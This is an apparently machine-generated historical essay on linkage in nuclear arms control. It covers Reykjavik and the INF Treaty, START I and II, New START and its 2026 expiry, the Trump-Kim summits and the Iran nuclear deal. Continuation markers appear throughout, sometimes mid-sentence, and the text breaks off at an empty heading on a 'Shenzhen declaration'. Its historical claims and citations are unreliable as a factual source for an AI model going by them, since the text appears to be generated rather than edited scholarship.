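Reagan had gone well beyond anything his allies had approved. They had already given him their views on abolition in February 1986, when he sent Nitze to Europe and Rowny to Asia to discuss the January plan. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, called Gorbachev's proposal dangerous and argued that a world without nuclear weapons would favour the East. NATO relied on American nuclear weapons to deter larger Soviet conventional forces. West Germany was the only European government that supported both abolishing nuclear weapons and removing all intermediate-range missiles from Europe.

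Reagan did not consult any of them again before he discussed abolition in October. Historians introducing a reprint of Reagan's *Address to the Nation on the Meetings With Soviet General Secretary Gorbachev* (1986) write that NATO allies and defence experts were astonished that he had apparently been willing to discard nuclear deterrence without asking them or Congress. Little consultation had seemed necessary because the meeting was to be short and no agreements were expected.

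The American military had a similar complaint. The Soviet chief of staff had been at the table all night, while none of the five Americans Reagan named to the group represented the Joint Chiefs. On 3 November Reagan signed a directive, largely Linhard's work, that told the government to plan for eliminating ballistic missiles. It left out what he and Shultz had told Gorbachev about eliminating all nuclear weapons. Even so, the Joint Chiefs replied that the country would need large increases in conventional spending to make up for the loss of the missiles. An annex to a White House paper had made much the same point about abolition before the February debate, so anyone preparing for Reykjavik could have found the objection there.

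The plan soon lost its supporters inside the White House. John Poindexter, the national security adviser, who had led the work on the directive, left in November over the Iran-Contra affair, a scandal about secret arms sales to Iran. His staff had written talking points for Reagan to use in telling the Joint Chiefs what he had said to Gorbachev, but the official who prepared Reagan for his 19 December meeting with the Chiefs had not given him the talking points.

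Gorbachev had trouble with his own military too, despite Akhromeyev's part in the talks. On 1 December he told senior colleagues that the generals were "hissing among themselves".

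## What happens when separated issues are tied together again, or untied?

The first treaty to restrict nuclear testing came out of nearly five years of talks on banning all tests. Those talks had stalled over inspections. An underground explosion can look like an earthquake from a distance, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites. By early 1963 it was asking for seven visits a year, and the Soviet Union was offering two or three. Tests in the atmosphere were much easier to detect from abroad. In August 1962 the United States and Britain had offered to ban tests everywhere except underground, but the Soviet Union refused.

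On 10 June 1963 President John F. Kennedy announced high-level talks in Moscow, still aiming for a complete ban on nuclear tests. On 2 July Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, said he would accept a ban that left out underground tests, but he tied it to a non-aggression pact between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance. Averell Harriman, Kennedy's envoy, opened talks in Moscow on 15 July alongside a British delegation. He could not commit America's allies to a pact, and West Germany feared that one would confirm the country's division. Khrushchev settled for a promise to consult the allies about it. Harriman gave up a clause allowing peaceful nuclear explosions, and Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, accepted a right to withdraw from the treaty. The negotiators initialled the treaty on 25 July, and the foreign ministers signed it on 5 August.

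Khrushchev had untied the test ban by dropping a linkage, so the governments could settle that issue alone. Setting aside underground tests was just as important, because it removed the need for inspectors. But it also let testing continue underground. The United States alone carried out roughly 700 more tests there, and governments did not sign a complete ban until 1996. With fallout no longer a worry, the public also had less reason to press for one.

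### The package after Reykjavik

At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Gorbachev again made an INF agreement depend on limits to SDI. Moscow dropped this link 139 days after the summit ended. According to Staples's *Overview of the INF Negotiations* (1988), a history by the staff of the US arms control agency, Moscow linked or unlinked INF at least four times between 1985 and 1987.

The delegations in Geneva got little done in that time. In early December the chief negotiators came back for four days and held fourteen meetings and informal contacts. The Soviets mostly complained that the Americans wanted the right to build up shorter-range missiles and to keep intermediate-range ones in Alaska, where they could reach Soviet territory. In January the Soviet delegation proposed a joint outline covering strategic, intermediate-range and space weapons, and tried to put off the details until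 the two sides had agreed on the outline.

The delay probably set the work back by less than 139 days, because the Americans spent part of it writing a treaty. They showed their allies an outline on 6 February 1987 and presented the full draft on 4 March, four days after Gorbachev dropped the link.

### Why the Politburo untied INF

Soviet officials were still defending the package in early February, when a group of prominent Americans, including Kissinger, Vance and Harold Brown, visited Moscow. According to the National Security Archive's (2019) summary of their meeting with Akhromeyev, he doubted that the Geneva talks would achieve anything in Reagan's last two years, but said Moscow was willing to continue if the issues stayed linked. The visitors told him that further progress was impossible if they did. Sakharov, whom Gorbachev had recently released from internal exile, also called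 for a separate INF agreement that winter.

On 25 February Alexander Yakovlev, one of Gorbachev's closest advisers, sent him a long memorandum about the American visit. Savranskaya and Blanton, in a chapter of Gassert, Geiger and Wentker's *The INF Treaty of 1987* (2021), credit it with persuading him. Yakovlev wrote mainly about American politics: the Iran-Contra scandal had weakened Reagan, the Republican right was strong, and an election was coming. If Gorbachev wanted a strategic arms treaty before Reagan left office, he had to sign a separate INF treaty soon. A bold offer would also soften the reaction in Europe to the Soviet Union's return to nuclear testing after a pause of about 18 months. The first new test took place on 26 February, the day the Politburo met.

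In the notes of that Politburo meeting, *On Soviet-American Relations and Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Armaments* (1987), Gromyko is the first to suggest taking the SS-20s, the main Soviet intermediate-range missiles, out of the package. He had agreed in January 1985 to link the three subjects and was now the Soviet head of state. He thought untying them would be a step backwards but might produce a partial agreement when a comprehensive one was unlikely.

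Yegor Ligachev, the party's second-ranking figure, pushed the idea harder, arguing that it would win over public opinion without weakening Soviet defences. Gorbachev seemed undecided. He said that nothing would impress the world more than untying the package and offering to cut 1,000 of the most powerful Soviet missiles. But when Ligachev asked what they would lose by removing the SS-20s, he answered, "We need SS-20s to delay the deployment of SDI". Sokolov, the defence minister, reminded him of the British and French missiles, and Gorbachev said there would be no war with Britain or France. He then asked whether they could trade the missiles for an agreement on Afghanistan, where Soviet troops had been fighting since 1979. Dobrynin told him this would not work.

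Shevardnadze wanted to offer something to make up for the nuclear test. Gorbachev gave the same reason at the end, saying that the renewed tests were working against them and "therefore let's untie the package". The National Security Archive thinks the leaders had probably made a preliminary decision before the formal session began. If so, the notes are better evidence of which arguments they found convincing than of who changed whose mind.

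Gorbachev had talked of waiting until mid-March, but he announced the decision on 28 February. The U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation to the Nuclear and Space Talks in Geneva* (1987) includes his statement that the two sides "effectively have a fully prepared accord" on intermediate-range missiles. He asked for nothing in return, but a treaty on strategic arms would still depend on keeping weapons out of space. Yuli Vorontsov, the new head of the Soviet delegation, told Nitze that evening that only a few INF issues remained. He imagined a ceremony at which the leaders would sign an INF treaty together with agreements in principle on the other two subjects.

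### Nine months of expert work

Finishing the INF treaty alone took until December. One difficulty was that the leaders had agreed at Reykjavik to let each side keep 100 warheads outside Europe. A country allowed 33 SS-20s can also have crews, spare parts and test flights for them, and an inspector who finds a missile has to work out whether it is one of the 33. Under a complete ban, any missile found after the destruction deadline is a violation.

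Nitze mentioned this solution to Vorontsov on the night of the announcement. On 17 June, at a lunch in Geneva, General Chervov offered to carry an informal proposal to Moscow. Under it, both sides would eliminate all their intermediate-range and shorter-range missiles worldwide, and the Americans would destroy theirs instead of converting them. Maynard Glitman, the chief American INF negotiator, got permission from Washington to respond favourably. Gorbachev publicly accepted the idea on 22 July in an interview with an Indonesian newspaper. Reagan had proposed a global ban on intermediate-range missiles in 1981, and Gorbachev had apparently raised a ban on both classes with Shultz in April, but Glitman and Chervov turned the idea into terms that their capitals could accept.

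The Americans had created a link too. On 28 February Gorbachev proposed to leave shorter-range missiles, with ranges of about 500 to 1,000 kilometres, for later talks. Washington insisted on including them in the same treaty, because from the right places they could hit many of the targets that SS-20s covered. A ban on one class would have been worth much less to NATO if Moscow could replace the banned missiles with the other class. Gorbachev's link to SDI had no such justification, because the Soviet Union could remove its SS-20s from Europe without being any more exposed to an American missile defence.

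The dispute over shorter-range missiles centred on the SS-23, which the Soviets called the Oka. They had tested it only to 400 kilometres and said the treaty should not cover it. Shultz told Gorbachev in Moscow on 14 April that if the Soviet Union kept the missile, the United States would have to deploy similar ones in Europe. Gorbachev complained that the Americans were forcing him to make one concession after another. Shultz replied, "I'm weeping for you", and Gorbachev gave way on the missile.

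Gorbachev made the concession without his chief of staff, Akhromeyev, who normally attended such meetings. Gorbachev and Shevardnadze invited him only for the second part, on strategic weapons, and did not tell him what they had agreed. The next day's newspapers made it look as though he had been there throughout. Sokolov called the concession a "state crime". He lost his job at the end of May, after a West German amateur pilot flew a light aircraft through Soviet air defences and landed in central Moscow. Officers kept trying to reopen the question until a week before the signing, and the leadership threatened some of them with party discipline.

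The concession may have been less one-sided than the officers claimed. Savranskaya and Blanton found papers for a meeting of senior Soviet officials on 16 October 1987 that gave a modified version of the missile a range of up to 600 kilometres. The officials who drafted the papers recommended not telling the Americans. If the papers are right, the modified missile fell within the treaty's own definition, and Gorbachev had overruled his experts on a point where their public position was misleading.

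Both governments also changed their positions on verification as they considered what they were asking for. The Soviet Union announced in late March that it would accept inspections at any time and place, which went further than the Americans wanted. But its negotiators in Geneva could not explain important parts of their position, and they began to fill in the details only in the second half of June. The Americans had asked to inspect suspicious undeclared sites, but they reconsidered once both sides had agreed on a complete ban, because Soviet inspectors would have had the same right to enter secret American facilities and private factories. The final treaty limited inspections to listed sites.

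As late as October, the Soviet negotiators disclosed that the first stage of the SS-20 looked so much like that of the SS-25, a strategic missile the treaty allowed, that an inspector could not easily tell them apart. A factory making SS-25s could therefore have concealed production of SS-20s. The two sides agreed that the United States would station 30 inspectors outside the assembly plant at Votkinsk, who could scan every missile canister that came out and open eight a year. Soviet inspectors got the same access to a plant in Utah. The United States could also ask the Soviets, up to six times a year, to open the roofs of SS-25 garages and move the missiles outside, where satellites could see them.

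The two governments kept one more dispute out of the treaty. In its draft of 27 April the Soviet delegation demanded, for the first time, that the treaty cover the American warheads on West Germany's Pershing IA missiles. The United States refused to negotiate about an ally's weapons. On 26 August Chancellor Helmut Kohl promised to dismantle the missiles once the two powers had carried out their agreement. Moscow got what it wanted without Washington having to concede that principle.

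On 2 December, six days before Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty, the Soviet delegation handed over the last of its data on missile numbers and locations. The Soviet Union then destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. In *The Reward of a Thing Well Done Is to Have Done It*, their introduction to the volume, Gassert, Geiger and Wentker put the total at 3 to 4 per cent of the existing nuclear arsenals.

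### Strategic arms after 1987

Gorbachev had a better reason to keep linking strategic arms to missile defence, because an American defence would matter more once the Soviet Union had fewer missiles. In a letter to Reagan on 28 October 1987, he wrote that the main obstacle was how long both countries would promise to stay in the ABM Treaty; he wanted ten years. Reagan left office in January 1989 without a strategic arms treaty.

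Shevardnadze dropped the link that September, when he met James Baker, the new secretary of state, in Wyoming. He said the Soviet Union would sign START without an agreement on defences, but would consider itself free to withdraw if the United States broke the ABM Treaty. Moscow kept some protection against an American defence, and the negotiators could finish their work without agreeing on which SDI tests were allowed.

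They needed another 22 months, which suggests that the link was not the only obstacle. They still had to agree on how to count the cruise missiles on a bomber, how to monitor mobile missiles, and how to share data from flight tests. They never found a way to verify sea-launched cruise missiles, the problem that Nitze and Akhromeyev had promised to solve at Reykjavik. Instead, each government made a political declaration, outside the treaty, that it would deploy no more than 880 nuclear ones. George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev signed START I on 31 July 1991.

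### Linkages that held agreements back

In January 1993 the United States and Russia signed START II, which required each to cut its arsenal to between 3,000 and 3,500 strategic warheads and give up land-based missiles with multiple warheads. The US Senate approved it in January 1996, but the Duma, the lower house of Russia's parliament, did not approve it until April 2000, and then only on the condition that it would not take effect until the United States had also ratified a set of agreements from 1997. These settled which former Soviet states were parties to the ABM Treaty and which defences against shorter-range missiles it allowed.

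Many Republican senators wanted to end the ABM Treaty and would not have voted to update it, and President Bill Clinton never sent the agreements to the Senate. His successor, George W. Bush, took the United States out of the treaty on 13 June 2002, and Russia declared the next day that it was no longer bound by START II. The Duma's condition had helped end START II without saving the ABM Treaty. The condition explains only part of the delay, because for years before 2000 deputies had also objected to the cost of replacing Russia's multiple-warhead missiles, the expansion of NATO, and American bombing in Iraq and Yugoslavia.

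START I survived the same American withdrawal. Moscow could have used the right to withdraw that Shevardnadze had reserved in 1989, but it stayed in until the treaty expired in 2009. By 2002 START I had been in force for more than seven years, and Russia would have lost inspections and limits on American forces by leaving. It lost much less by abandoning a treaty that had never taken effect.

A similar dispute arose over New START, which was due to expire in February 2021. The two presidents could extend it by up to five years without going back to the Senate. In 2020 the Trump administration made an extension conditional on including China and covering all warheads, including the short-range ones New START left out. China had roughly 300 warheads, while the United States and Russia had several thousand each. A Chinese official said China would gladly join if the United States reduced its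 arsenal to China's level. China sent no delegation to the talks in Vienna that June, where the American negotiators had set out Chinese flags.

By the autumn Washington no longer insisted that China join at once. On 16 October Vladimir Putin offered to extend the treaty for a year without conditions, and Washington refused. Four days later Moscow offered to freeze its total number of warheads for that year as well, if the United States did the same and made no further demands. The Americans wanted to define what counted as a warhead and to verify the freeze, and the two sides had not reached an agreement when Trump left office. Joe Biden dropped both demands and proposed a full five-year extension on 21 January 2021. The two governments completed it on 3 February, two days before the treaty would have expired.

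Critics of Biden's decision can fairly say that the linkage had led Russia to offer a limit on all its warheads, which it had not previously accepted. Russia lost its incentive to repeat that offer once it had its extension. But an unverified one-year freeze would have been worth little, and waiting for a better one risked losing New START's inspections and limits. The two countries did not agree on a replacement in the five extra years before the treaty expired in February 2026. That supports the critics up to a point, although Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 would probably have wrecked talks on a broader agreement anyway.

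### Did untying cause the agreements?

| Agreement | Linked to | Untied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | Non-aggression pact | July 1963 | Signed within a month |
| INF, first link | Strategic and space weapons | November 1985 | No treaty in almost 11 months |
| INF, second link | SDI limits and strategic arms | February 1987 | Signed after 9 months |
| START I | Agreement on missile defence | September 1989 | Signed after 22 months |
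| START II | 1997 ABM agreements | Never | Never in force |
| New START extension | China and all warheads | January 2021 | Completed within two weeks |

A government that has decided it wants an agreement will usually drop its conditions, so untying may be more a sign of that decision than a cause of the agreement. The second row is the most useful check, because INF was free of any link to space weapons from the Geneva summit of November 1985 until Reykjavik, yet the two sides did not reach a treaty. They disagreed about SS-20s in Asia, shorter-range missiles and whether any American Pershing IIs could stay in Europe. Untying worked in 1987 because the leaders had by then settled much of this.

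The Soviet economy is a common alternative explanation. It helps explain why Gorbachev wanted agreements at all, because he thought the arms race was devastating it. But it does not explain why he untied INF in February rather than the previous October, because the economy had changed little in between. The treaty also did not promise large savings, since it covered few of the weapons and the SS-23s were expensive to destroy.

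Iran-Contra fits the timing much better. The scandal broke in November 1986, and Yakovlev relied on it in his memorandum. The return to nuclear testing fits even more closely, because both Shevardnadze and Gorbachev mentioned it when arguing for the decision. But both events are reasons for untying the package, so they do not conflict with the claim that untying it allowed the treaty to go ahead.

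Savranskaya and Blanton also argue that Gorbachev's circle had lost much of its fear of SDI by early 1987, partly because physicists such as Velikhov doubted that it could work. As early as March 1986, Gorbachev had told the Politburo to stop being afraid of it. But on 26 February 1987 he told the Politburo that he needed the SS-20s to delay SDI, and two days later Vorontsov anxiously asked Nitze about American talk of early deployment. Fading fear of SDI is a more convincing explanation for September 1989, when Reagan had left office and Congress was cutting the programme's budget.

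American officials preferred to credit their own firmness. Staples attributes the treaty mainly to American persistence and NATO solidarity. The historian Stephan Kieninger similarly emphasises NATO's decision to deploy its own missiles in 1983. Shultz believed that the Soviet Union would not give up its SS-20s until it faced something comparable. The Pershing II could reach Soviet targets in less than 15 minutes, and Gorbachev called it a gun pressed to the Soviet Union's temple. Deployment cannot explain why the breakthrough came in 1987, but it does explain why an INF treaty was worth having for Moscow even without limits on SDI, since the treaty would remove the Pershings.

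Kieninger adds that Shultz had given up Kissinger's practice of judging every dispute with Moscow by its effect on the whole relationship. Under Carter, the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan had cut off nearly all contact. Shultz was willing to make progress on one subject while the two governments quarrelled about others, so Gorbachev could untie INF from SDI in 1987 without facing a new American demand about Afghanistan.

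### The case for linking first

Linkage may still have produced the terms that made the treaty possible. At Reykjavik the Soviet side agreed to remove all its intermediate-range missiles from Europe and to cut its warheads in Asia by more than three-quarters. According to Savranskaya and Blanton, the defence ministry accepted this only because the package also included limits on SDI and a stricter ABM Treaty. If Gorbachev had asked his generals in September 1986 to approve the INF terms alone, they might well have refused. By February the Americans had the terms in writing and the world knew about them. Sokolov and his colleagues would then have been objecting to a concession the Soviet Union had already made in public, and few of them wanted to oppose the general secretary openly.

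On this account, the promise of limits on SDI persuaded the Soviet military to accept concessions, and Gorbachev kept those concessions after the promise had failed. Keeping them benefited Washington even though Reagan had given up nothing. It also helps explain why the officers were so bitter about the SS-23, since they had already lost the limits on SDI they were counting on.

But the evidence from before Reykjavik weakens this argument. On 25 September 1986, while INF was still untied, the Soviet delegation in Geneva proposed equal limits of 100 warheads each in Europe. It also accepted the principle of equal numbers worldwide and dropped its demand for a freeze on British and French forces. Gorbachev made these large concessions without getting any limits on SDI in return. The package therefore produced at most the later steps, which were the complete withdrawal from Europe and the cuts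 in Asia.

The Reykjavik summit probably led to larger cuts in the INF Treaty, and perhaps to an earlier agreement, even though the link to SDI then held the treaty up for several months. Without the summit, the delegations might have reached an interim agreement in 1987 that left 100 warheads on each side in Europe and many more Soviet ones in Asia. That agreement would have cut less and been harder to verify. Whether Gorbachev needed the package to get that far depends on what Akhromeyev and the General Staff would have accepted without it, and the General Staff's archives are still closed.

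## How have leader-led proposals fared since the Cold War?

START I took nine years to negotiate. Eight weeks after signing it, George H. W. Bush announced large changes to a different group of weapons without negotiating them. In a televised speech on 27 September 1991, he said the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and short-range missile warheads, take short-range nuclear weapons off its ships and attack submarines, and stop keeping bombers on constant alert. He invited Gorbachev to do the same. Gorbachev answered on 5 October with a similar list, and Boris Yeltsin, president of newly independent Russia, repeated and extended Gorbachev's promises in January 1992. These announcements are known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives.

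Bush was in a hurry because Soviet hardliners had tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August, and the country was breaking up with thousands of short-range nuclear weapons scattered across its republics. A treaty would have been slow because the same guns can fire nuclear and ordinary shells, so inspectors would have had to count the shells themselves. The announcements worked much faster than START I, which did not take effect until December 1994. By May 1992 Russia had collected the short-range weapons from the other former republics, and in July Bush announced that the American withdrawals were complete.

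Bush's advisers spent about three weeks on the speech, so the initiatives were not improvised. They were also easy to reciprocate because neither leader asked his forces to give up much that they still wanted. American commanders saw little use for nuclear artillery after the Warsaw Pact collapsed, and Moscow worried about losing control of its own weapons. Each step was acceptable by itself, so the leaders did not have to negotiate a trade.

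But the two governments never told each other how many short-range weapons they had, and there were no inspections. Outside estimates of the Soviet stockpile in 1991 differ by thousands, so no foreign government can be sure what share Russia destroyed. American officials have complained since 2004 that Russia did not complete the cuts it promised. In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, called Russia's superiority in these weapons an "intolerable disadvantage" (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). Promises like these are also easy to abandon. Bush removed nuclear cruise missiles from attack submarines, and the United States is now developing a new one for them.

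### Two outlines, in 1997 and 2002

Bill Clinton and Yeltsin tried to set the terms of a treaty in advance. In Helsinki on 21 March 1997 they agreed that START III would limit each side to between 2,000 and 2,500 strategic warheads by the end of 2007. They also wanted it to open warhead stockpiles to some scrutiny and require the destruction of warheads, which no earlier treaty had done. However, they agreed that negotiations would begin only once START II entered into force, which it never did, so formal negotiations never began. Officials held preliminary discussions from 1999, in which Russia wanted a limit of 1,500 warheads and the United States did not want to go below 2,000.

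START III is poor evidence about whether experts could have completed the leaders' outline. They never got a proper chance, because Washington was using the prospect of lower limits to persuade the Duma to approve START II. Clinton and Yeltsin could have had delegations start work in 1997 on the hardest technical problem, how to inspect a warhead without revealing its design, and postponed only the signing.

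George W. Bush wanted much less detail. In November 2001 he announced that the United States would cut its deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 over the next decade, whatever Russia did. Vladimir Putin planned similar cuts but wanted a binding text, so on 24 May 2002 they signed the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty, usually called the Moscow Treaty, which had five short articles. It limited each country to no more than 1,700 to 2,200 strategic warheads by 31 December 2012 and referred to the two presidents' earlier statements for what this meant.

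The two governments did not agree on a definition of a strategic warhead or on any counting rules. They did not have to destroy anything, so they could put warheads in storage and later redeploy them. The limit applied only on December 31, 2012, the day the treaty expired.

The 2002 Moscow Treaty had no inspections of its own. Officials relied on those under START I, which expired in December 2009, three years before the Moscow Treaty's deadline for reductions. For the next 14 months, neither the United States nor Russia had the right to inspect the other's strategic forces.

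The Senate approved the Moscow Treaty by 95 votes to 0, and both countries made the cuts. The leaders agreed quickly because each was willing to make the reductions anyway. The treaty probably had little effect on how many weapons either side kept, and a country that seriously doubted the other's intentions would have wanted much more from the treaty.

### Numbers from leaders, a text from experts

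Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev gave their negotiators more guidance in July 2009, though they left a wide range for the limit on missiles and bombers. The negotiators settled on two limits, which was easier than choosing a single number. New START limited deployed missiles and bombers to 700 and set a second limit of 800 that also counted non-deployed launchers and bombers, according to *Responding to Putin’s Proposal to Extend New START*, from the Stanford research centre CISAC. The two limits let the United States keep some empty launchers without counting them as deployed.

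The presidents stayed involved after setting the numbers. In February 2010, when the text was nearly finished, Romania agreed to host American missile defence interceptors, and Medvedev tried to reopen the question of defences. Obama refused by telephone and was prepared to lose the treaty over it. They signed in April, with a line in the preamble about the relationship between offensive and defensive weapons. Russia separately stated, much as Shevardnadze had in 1989, that it might withdraw if American defences grew too much. At that point only a president could credibly refuse to link missile defence to the treaty again, and the delegations needed that refusal to finish.

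New START's detailed text did not keep inspections going. CISAC recounts that both countries suspended them in 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia refused to resume them in 2022, and in February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty because of American support for Ukraine. The United States stopped meeting its own verification duties that June. Both governments said they would still observe the numerical limits, so for its last three years the treaty worked much like the promises of 1991.

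### Singapore and Hanoi

Donald Trump started negotiations with North Korea at the leader level. He agreed in March 2018 to meet Kim Jong-un, cancelled in May and then changed his mind. While the meeting was cancelled, Stephen Sestanovich called it "completely uncharted territory" for both men in an interview with the Council on Foreign Relations. Reagan and Gorbachev had at least met once before Reykjavik, but Jack Matlock, Reagan's top Soviet adviser, who played Gorbachev in a rehearsal, still admitted that he had no idea what Gorbachev would say. Sestanovich nevertheless thought Trump and Kim would lose something by not meeting, because they could learn certain things about each other only by talking.

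American and North Korean diplomats started drafting a statement at the end of May, and Trump and Kim signed it at their summit in Singapore on 12 June. It had four points: new relations between the countries, a lasting peace, North Korea's commitment "to work toward complete denuclearization of the Korean Peninsula", and the return of soldiers' remains. It did not define denuclearization, set a timetable for it or provide for inspections. Americans generally took denuclearization to mean that North Korea would give up its weapons, but North Korean officials had long used the same words to include the American nuclear weapons that protect South Korea. At his press conference, Trump also promised to suspend military exercises with South Korea. That promise was not in the statement and surprised the South Korean government.

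The statement called for follow-up talks, but they hardly took place. Stephen Biegun became the American envoy in August 2018 and held his first detailed negotiations in Pyongyang the following February, three weeks before the next summit. His counterpart, Kim Hyok Chol, could discuss subjects such as diplomatic offices but apparently had no authority to negotiate about nuclear weapons, a subject Kim Jong-un kept for himself.

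Trump and Kim met in Hanoi on 27 and 28 February 2019. The table combines what North Korean foreign minister Ri Yong Ho told reporters that night with the contents of a paper Trump gave Kim, which leaked a month later.

| | Asked the other side for | Offered |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea | An end to the civilian parts of five UN sanctions resolutions from 2016 and 2017 | Permanent dismantling of the plutonium and uranium plants at Yongbyon, with American experts present; a written promise to stop nuclear and long-range missile tests |
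| United States | Transfer of all nuclear weapons and bomb fuel to the United States; an end to the missile, chemical and biological programmes; a full declaration and inspections | Sanctions relief after disarmament, and a better economic future |

Ri called his side's request partial because it concerned five of eleven resolutions. Trump said the North Koreans wanted all the sanctions lifted. Both claims had some merit. The five resolutions accounted for most of the economic pressure, because they blocked most of North Korea's exports, including coal, textiles and seafood, and restricted its oil imports. Yongbyon was the centre of the nuclear programme, but American officials believed that North Korea was also enriching uranium elsewhere. Giving up Yongbyon would also have left the country's existing bombs in place.

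The leaders cancelled their lunch and the signing ceremony. In January Biegun had spoken of acting on all the Singapore commitments "simultaneously and in parallel", and a North Korean who heard him could reasonably have expected a step-by-step deal. In March, however, he said that the United States would not pursue denuclearisation incrementally.

Trump and Kim met again briefly on 30 June at the border between the two Koreas and agreed to restart expert talks within weeks. The talks took place in Stockholm on 5 October and lasted about eight hours. Kim Myong Gil, the new North Korean negotiator, said the Americans had come empty-handed. The State Department said the American negotiators had brought creative ideas and that the two countries could not overcome 70 years of hostility in a single Saturday. It accepted a Swedish invitation to return in two weeks, but North Korea did not.

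### Was a deal available?

Many critics blame poor preparation. Borda, in his thesis on the Trump-Kim summits, expected to find that Trump had prepared too little and relied too much on his own abilities. He calls Hanoi "a historic near miss" and thinks better summit diplomacy could have secured an interim agreement. Accounts from two participants partly support this view. Choe Son Hui, a North Korean vice foreign minister, said that Trump had been open to easing sanctions, provided he could restore them if North Korea resumed its nuclear activities, but that his advisers objected. John Bolton, then the national security adviser, wrote in his memoir that Trump asked Kim to add something to the offer, such as giving up long-range missiles. Both had reasons to slant their accounts. But if they were roughly right, North Korea might have traded Yongbyon and something else for limited sanctions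 relief, and experts should have explored that exchange months earlier.

The other explanation is that no deal would have been acceptable to both sides. North Korea had never offered to surrender the bombs it had already built, while the United States was asking for all of them, along with weapons that had hardly featured in the Singapore statement. In 2022 North Korea passed a law calling its nuclear status irreversible. More meetings could not have reconciled those positions. The Stockholm talks weakly support this explanation. North Korea finally had an expert channel and chose not to keep using it, but the talks lasted only one day and followed a humiliating summit.

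The two explanations apply to different deals. The leaders probably could not have agreed on terms for complete disarmament. They might have agreed on a smaller exchange, but they never found out because Trump demanded all or nothing and Kim asked for a lot in return. Preparation would at least have shown the Americans which deal Kim was willing to discuss. But sending Biegun earlier would have done little good while the North Korean negotiator was not allowed to talk about nuclear weapons.

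### A deal without a leaders' summit

The Iran nuclear deal of 14 July 2015 came about in almost the opposite way. Obama and the Iranian president, Hassan Rouhani, spoke once by telephone in 2013 and never met. American and Iranian officials explored terms through a back channel in Oman, and then foreign ministers from Iran, the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China took over. The talks covered Iran's nuclear programme and the sanctions tied to it, but not its missiles or its support for armed groups abroad. The negotiators reached an interim agreement in November 2013 and an outline in April 2015. The final text, including five annexes, was about 150 pages long.

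In February 2015 two nuclear scientists joined the talks: Ernest Moniz, the US energy secretary, and Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation. Without specialists in the room, it is hard to find technical trades like the one the two sides made. The Americans wanted Iran to need at least a year to produce enough material for one bomb. That time depends on the number and quality of the centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium) a country is running, and on how much partly enriched uranium it already has. Iran did not want to be seen dismantling its whole industry. It agreed to cut its stock of low-enriched uranium from about 10,000 kilograms to 300, which made it safer to let it keep enriching with 5,060 centrifuges.

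This careful work did not keep the United States in the deal. Trump withdrew on 8 May 2018 and restored sanctions, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the nuclear limits. He objected that some limits would expire and that the deal did not cover missiles or Iran's conduct in the region, which the negotiators had left out to make an agreement possible. About a year later, Iran began to exceed the limits.

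Obama did not submit the Iran nuclear deal as a treaty because he could not have got two-thirds of the Senate to approve it. That made it easier for Trump to leave, but Senate approval might not have stopped him. The Senate had approved the ABM Treaty by 88 votes to 2, and George W. Bush still withdrew from it. The Iranian experts and their counterparts produced terms that inspectors could check, so everyone could see which government stopped complying first, but the experts could not make a later president want the agreement.

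### Putin's offer and the end of New START

New START's only permitted extension, which followed the 2020 dispute over China, was due to end on 5 February 2026. On 22 September 2025 Putin told his Security Council that Russia would observe the treaty's main limits for another year if the United States "acts in a similar spirit". Liang (2025), in *Russia Proposes One-Year New START Extension*, notes that Putin did not ask for an agreement or even an American announcement. But Putin said the arrangement would end if the United States took steps to upset the balance of deterrence, such as preparing to put missile defence interceptors in space. His offer resembled the initiatives of 1991, but it included an old condition about missile defence.

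Putin's proposal also had the same weakness, because it did not offer to bring back inspections. CISAC judged that without them the United States would find it harder to check whether Russia was keeping to the limit on warheads. In January 2025 the US government had assessed that Russia might have exceeded that limit during 2024. CISAC still thought a one-year extension was worth trying, because the United States had about 3,700 warheads in its active stockpile and so could respond if Russia cheated, and because Trump could make his acceptance conditional on new bilateral talks.

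The main reason to hesitate was China's growing arsenal, because American planners wanted the option of responding to it by putting stored warheads back on missiles. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American delegation for New START, thought China's buildup was a reason to accept. She points out in *New START ends. But a one-year extension could bring many benefits* (Gottemoeller, 2026) that the United States could have kept preparing for a larger Chinese force during the year without Russia rapidly adding warheads at the same time.

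Trump initially called Putin's proposal a "good idea", but Russia's foreign ministry said on 4 February that it had received no formal answer. The next day Trump called New START "a badly negotiated deal" that "is being grossly violated", as Cyprus Mail reported. He wrote that "nuclear experts" should work on a better, more modern treaty instead.

This appears to return the work to experts, as is normal, but they need to know what they are negotiating and with whom. In the following weeks, American officials gave different answers. DiNanno wanted to cover all Russian nuclear weapons and the growth of China's stockpile, but did not explain where such broad talks would take place. Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, favoured multilateral talks. Trump had told The New York Times in January that he would make a deal with Russia without China. On 6 February, China's disarmament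 ambassador, Shen Jian, said his country would not take part in disarmament negotiations at this stage.

Officials also could not settle what to do in the meantime. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, told parliament on 11 February that Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. When asked about an informal understanding, Yeaw answered, "I know of no such agreement", and added that the matter was "still in the President's hands", according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026). Bush had begun in 1991 by announcing what his own forces would do, but Trump gave no such order in public, so any restraint depended on each side watching the other.

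Little had changed by the summer. In June Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, said Moscow had noticed American signals about discussing some aspects of the subject. *Рябков* (2026), in the Russian government newspaper Российская газета, reported that he saw no real dialogue yet and that one would require, among other things, a change in American policy towards Russia.

### The Shenzhen declaration

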